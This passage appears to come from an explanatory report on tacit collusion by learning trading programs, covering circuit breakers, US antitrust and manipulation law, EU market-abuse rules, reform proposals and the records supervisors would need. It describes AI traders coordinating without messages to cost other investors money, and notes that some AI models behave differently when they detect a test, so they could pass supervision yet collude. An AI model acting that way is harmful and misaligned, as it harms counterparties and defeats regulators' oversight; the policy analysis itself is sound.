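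Brunnermeier doubts that halts would work well even in a crash. AI traders could rush to trade before a halt, trigger one to shut out rivals, or take positions for the auction that reopens the market. Switching off every AI trader could also interrupt hedges and remove most of the market makers. He would instead keep a separate, slower market where people could go on trading.

Separate markets would divide costs differently even when nothing went wrong. In the earlier wholesaler example, moving half the ordinary traders off the exchange raised the price for those who stayed from $100.20 to $100.33. A fund that needed the fast market could face a similar increase.

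Brunnermeier suggests frequent auctions, random clearing times and less detailed public data to make it harder for colluding agents to punish those that break ranks. Judging by the simulations, less public data could restore competition among speculators in quiet markets but weaken it among market makers. He also proposes requiring a variety of trading systems, but in Kohli's simulations, spreading clients across ten providers hardly reduced synchronised selling.

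### The agreement that US antitrust law requires

If a supervisor found that programs had cost other investors money by coordinating silently, those investors would still need to show some form of agreement to bring a claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Section 1 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), investors must also point to facts that suggest an agreement before they can demand a firm's internal records. Programs that exchange no messages leave no evidence comparable to the recorded telephone calls available to the Nasdaq investors.

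A shared supplier might connect firms that do not communicate directly. In the British survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to 凤凰网. The Department of Justice sued the rent-software company RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords had agreed to share private data through it. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that hotels' separate licences for the same pricing software did not by themselves restrain trade.

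Even with proof of an agreement, the people who bear the loss might not be entitled to sue. In a 2021 case alleging that banks had rigged the LIBOR interest rate, the federal appeals court in New York ruled that investors who had bought their bonds from third parties could not bring antitrust claims against the banks.

Noise traders in Kyle's market are in a similar position. The speculators gain by holding back their trading, but the noise traders may have bought from an independent market maker that raised its prices in response. That market maker would have a better claim because it dealt directly with the speculators, although it has passed the loss on to the noise traders. Customers of market makers that coordinate on wide spreads are also better placed to recover their money than noise traders, because they traded with the firms that overcharged them.

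Securities law can also displace antitrust law. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed an antitrust case over share offerings because the case clashed with the SEC's supervision of the same conduct.

### When coordination might count as manipulation

US manipulation law usually depends on purpose or deception. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act covers trades that move a price if their purpose is to induce others to trade. Section 10(b), the general anti-fraud provision, requires both manipulation or deception and a culpable state of mind, which means intent or, in most courts, recklessness. A speculator that buys 250 shares instead of 333 deceives nobody, because it has no general duty to trade on everything it knows.

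Programs that push a price up and then sell to trend followers come closer to manipulation, but their owner may not have intended to manipulate the price. The owner's position would be weaker if it saw the pattern in test results and left the program running.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on intent. Article 12 covers trades, orders and other behaviour likely to give misleading signals or to secure a price at an abnormal or artificial level. A firm can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Britain kept this wording when it left the EU. Criminal cases generally require intent or knowledge, but regulators can impose fines without proving intent.

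| Behaviour without communication | US antitrust law | US manipulation rules | EU and UK market-abuse rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculators hold back | No agreement | Unlikely to apply | Doubtful |
| Market makers keep spreads wide | No agreement | Unlikely to apply | Doubtful |
| Programs push up a price and sell | No agreement | Possible if purpose can be shown | More likely to apply |

The first two rows are doubtful in Europe because of the word "artificial". When A and B hold back, the average price of their $101 share is $100.50 instead of $100.67, but that price still comes from genuine orders. A regulator would have to argue that a price is artificial whenever traders could have competed harder.

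European competition law is slightly wider than the Sherman Act because it also bans "concerted practices" that fall short of an agreement. These still require some contact between firms, and firms remain free to adapt intelligently to what rivals do. European law also lets more of the losers claim when firms have broken it. In *Kone* (2014), the EU's highest court ruled that a cartel's victims can include customers of firms outside the cartel that raised their prices because of it. A noise trader who dealt with an independent market maker could use that argument in Europe, but would first have to prove that the speculators had broken competition law.

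People who lose money to market abuse do not automatically receive compensation when a supervisor finds that it occurred. The EU leaves compensation largely to national law. In Britain, the FCA can require payments to people who lost money. It did so in 2017, when Tesco agreed to compensate investors after publishing misleading information about its profits.

Other British rules protect a firm's own customers better than the people it trades against. The FCA intends to hold bosses responsible for AI agents through its rules on senior managers and its consumer duty, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The consumer duty could help a saver whose adviser's agent performed badly, but it would not normally help a stranger who sold shares to that agent on an exchange. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee considers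 liability and compensation unresolved even for customers.

### Whether the law should change

One argument for leaving the law alone is that no one has proven harm. Another is that a court would struggle to tell coordination from caution. Suppose A and B each estimate that a share priced at $100 is worth only $100.75. If they compete fully, each will buy 250 shares, exactly as many as a cartel member would buy if it believed the share was worth $101. If the share turns out to be worth $101, their orders and profits will look like a cartel's.

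Liability for outcomes could therefore punish firms for honest doubt or sensible risk limits, and some might stop trading. If B left the market, A would buy 500 shares on its own. The other side would lose $250, as it would to a cartel of A and B, so a rule meant to protect investors would not reduce their losses.

The main argument for change is that the present law relies on evidence that learning programs may never produce. Goldstein points out that regulators have relied on signs of communication or intent because they believed people could hardly sustain collusion without either. If programs can, regulators can no longer take reassurance from a lack of messages. The losers are also unlikely to bring a case, since a loss of a few cents per trade is impossible to see and too small for most people to sue over.

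Brunnermeier raises the possibility of reversing the burden of proof and basing liability on outcomes. A firm can inspect and retrain its own program, so it is better placed than an outside investor to explain what the program does. But he also argues that nobody may be able to explain some AI decisions, so a firm could lose because it cannot prove that its program did nothing wrong.

A narrower rule would require firms to test their programs and give supervisors the results. A forced-deviation test like Tran and Yu's could reveal punishment, but not coordination that arises because both programs have learned to be too cautious. Brunnermeier notes that some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, so a program could pass and still coordinate in the market. Thierry Foucault, who worked on the market-maker simulations with Colliard, told the Atlanta Fed panel that his team found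 its algorithms easy to describe but hard to predict. A rule based on today's programs could therefore have unexpected effects on later ones.

### The records needed to measure the loss

A supervisor would measure each group's total losses by adding up q × (p − v) across its trades, where q is the number of shares bought (negative for sales), p is the trade price, and v is the share's value once the news is out. It would need considerably more information to separate out the loss added by coordination.

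| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Type of account behind each order | Whether retail investors, index funds, other institutions or market makers lost |
| Every order and cancellation, with exact times | How each firm reacted when a rival became more aggressive |
| The program that chose each trade, the one that executed it, and their versions | Which trades involved learning, and what changed after an update |
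| The signal and risk limits each program had at the time | Whether a small order reflected coordination, doubt or a limit on risk |
| Fees, rebates and payments between firms | Who kept the money after costs |

Supervisors already hold some of the relevant data. European and British transaction reports name the buyer and seller and identify the person or algorithm responsible for choosing the trade and for carrying it out. However, an algorithm's code number doesn't show whether it learns. The US Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of orders in shares and options, links orders to customer accounts. Neither system routinely collects the signals that trading programs receive, and records of a fund's trades don't identify the savers whose money it invests.

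A small added loss would still be hard to detect. Suppose a share's price typically moves 2% a day and coordination adds 0.01% to the cost of a trade. If a supervisor uses the next day's price as the share's value, it needs about 160,000 independent trades to detect the added cost by the usual standard of two standard errors. Using the price five minutes later reduces the number to about 2,000 because that price is much less noisy, but it won't reflect news that takes longer to come out. Comparing the periods before and after a firm installed a learning program would take twice as many trades in each period.

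Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that supervisors have begun using AI on their own data to monitor exposures and communications. Monitoring communications could catch traders who arrange prices by message, but supervisors would have to analyse orders to find programs that coordinate through prices alone.
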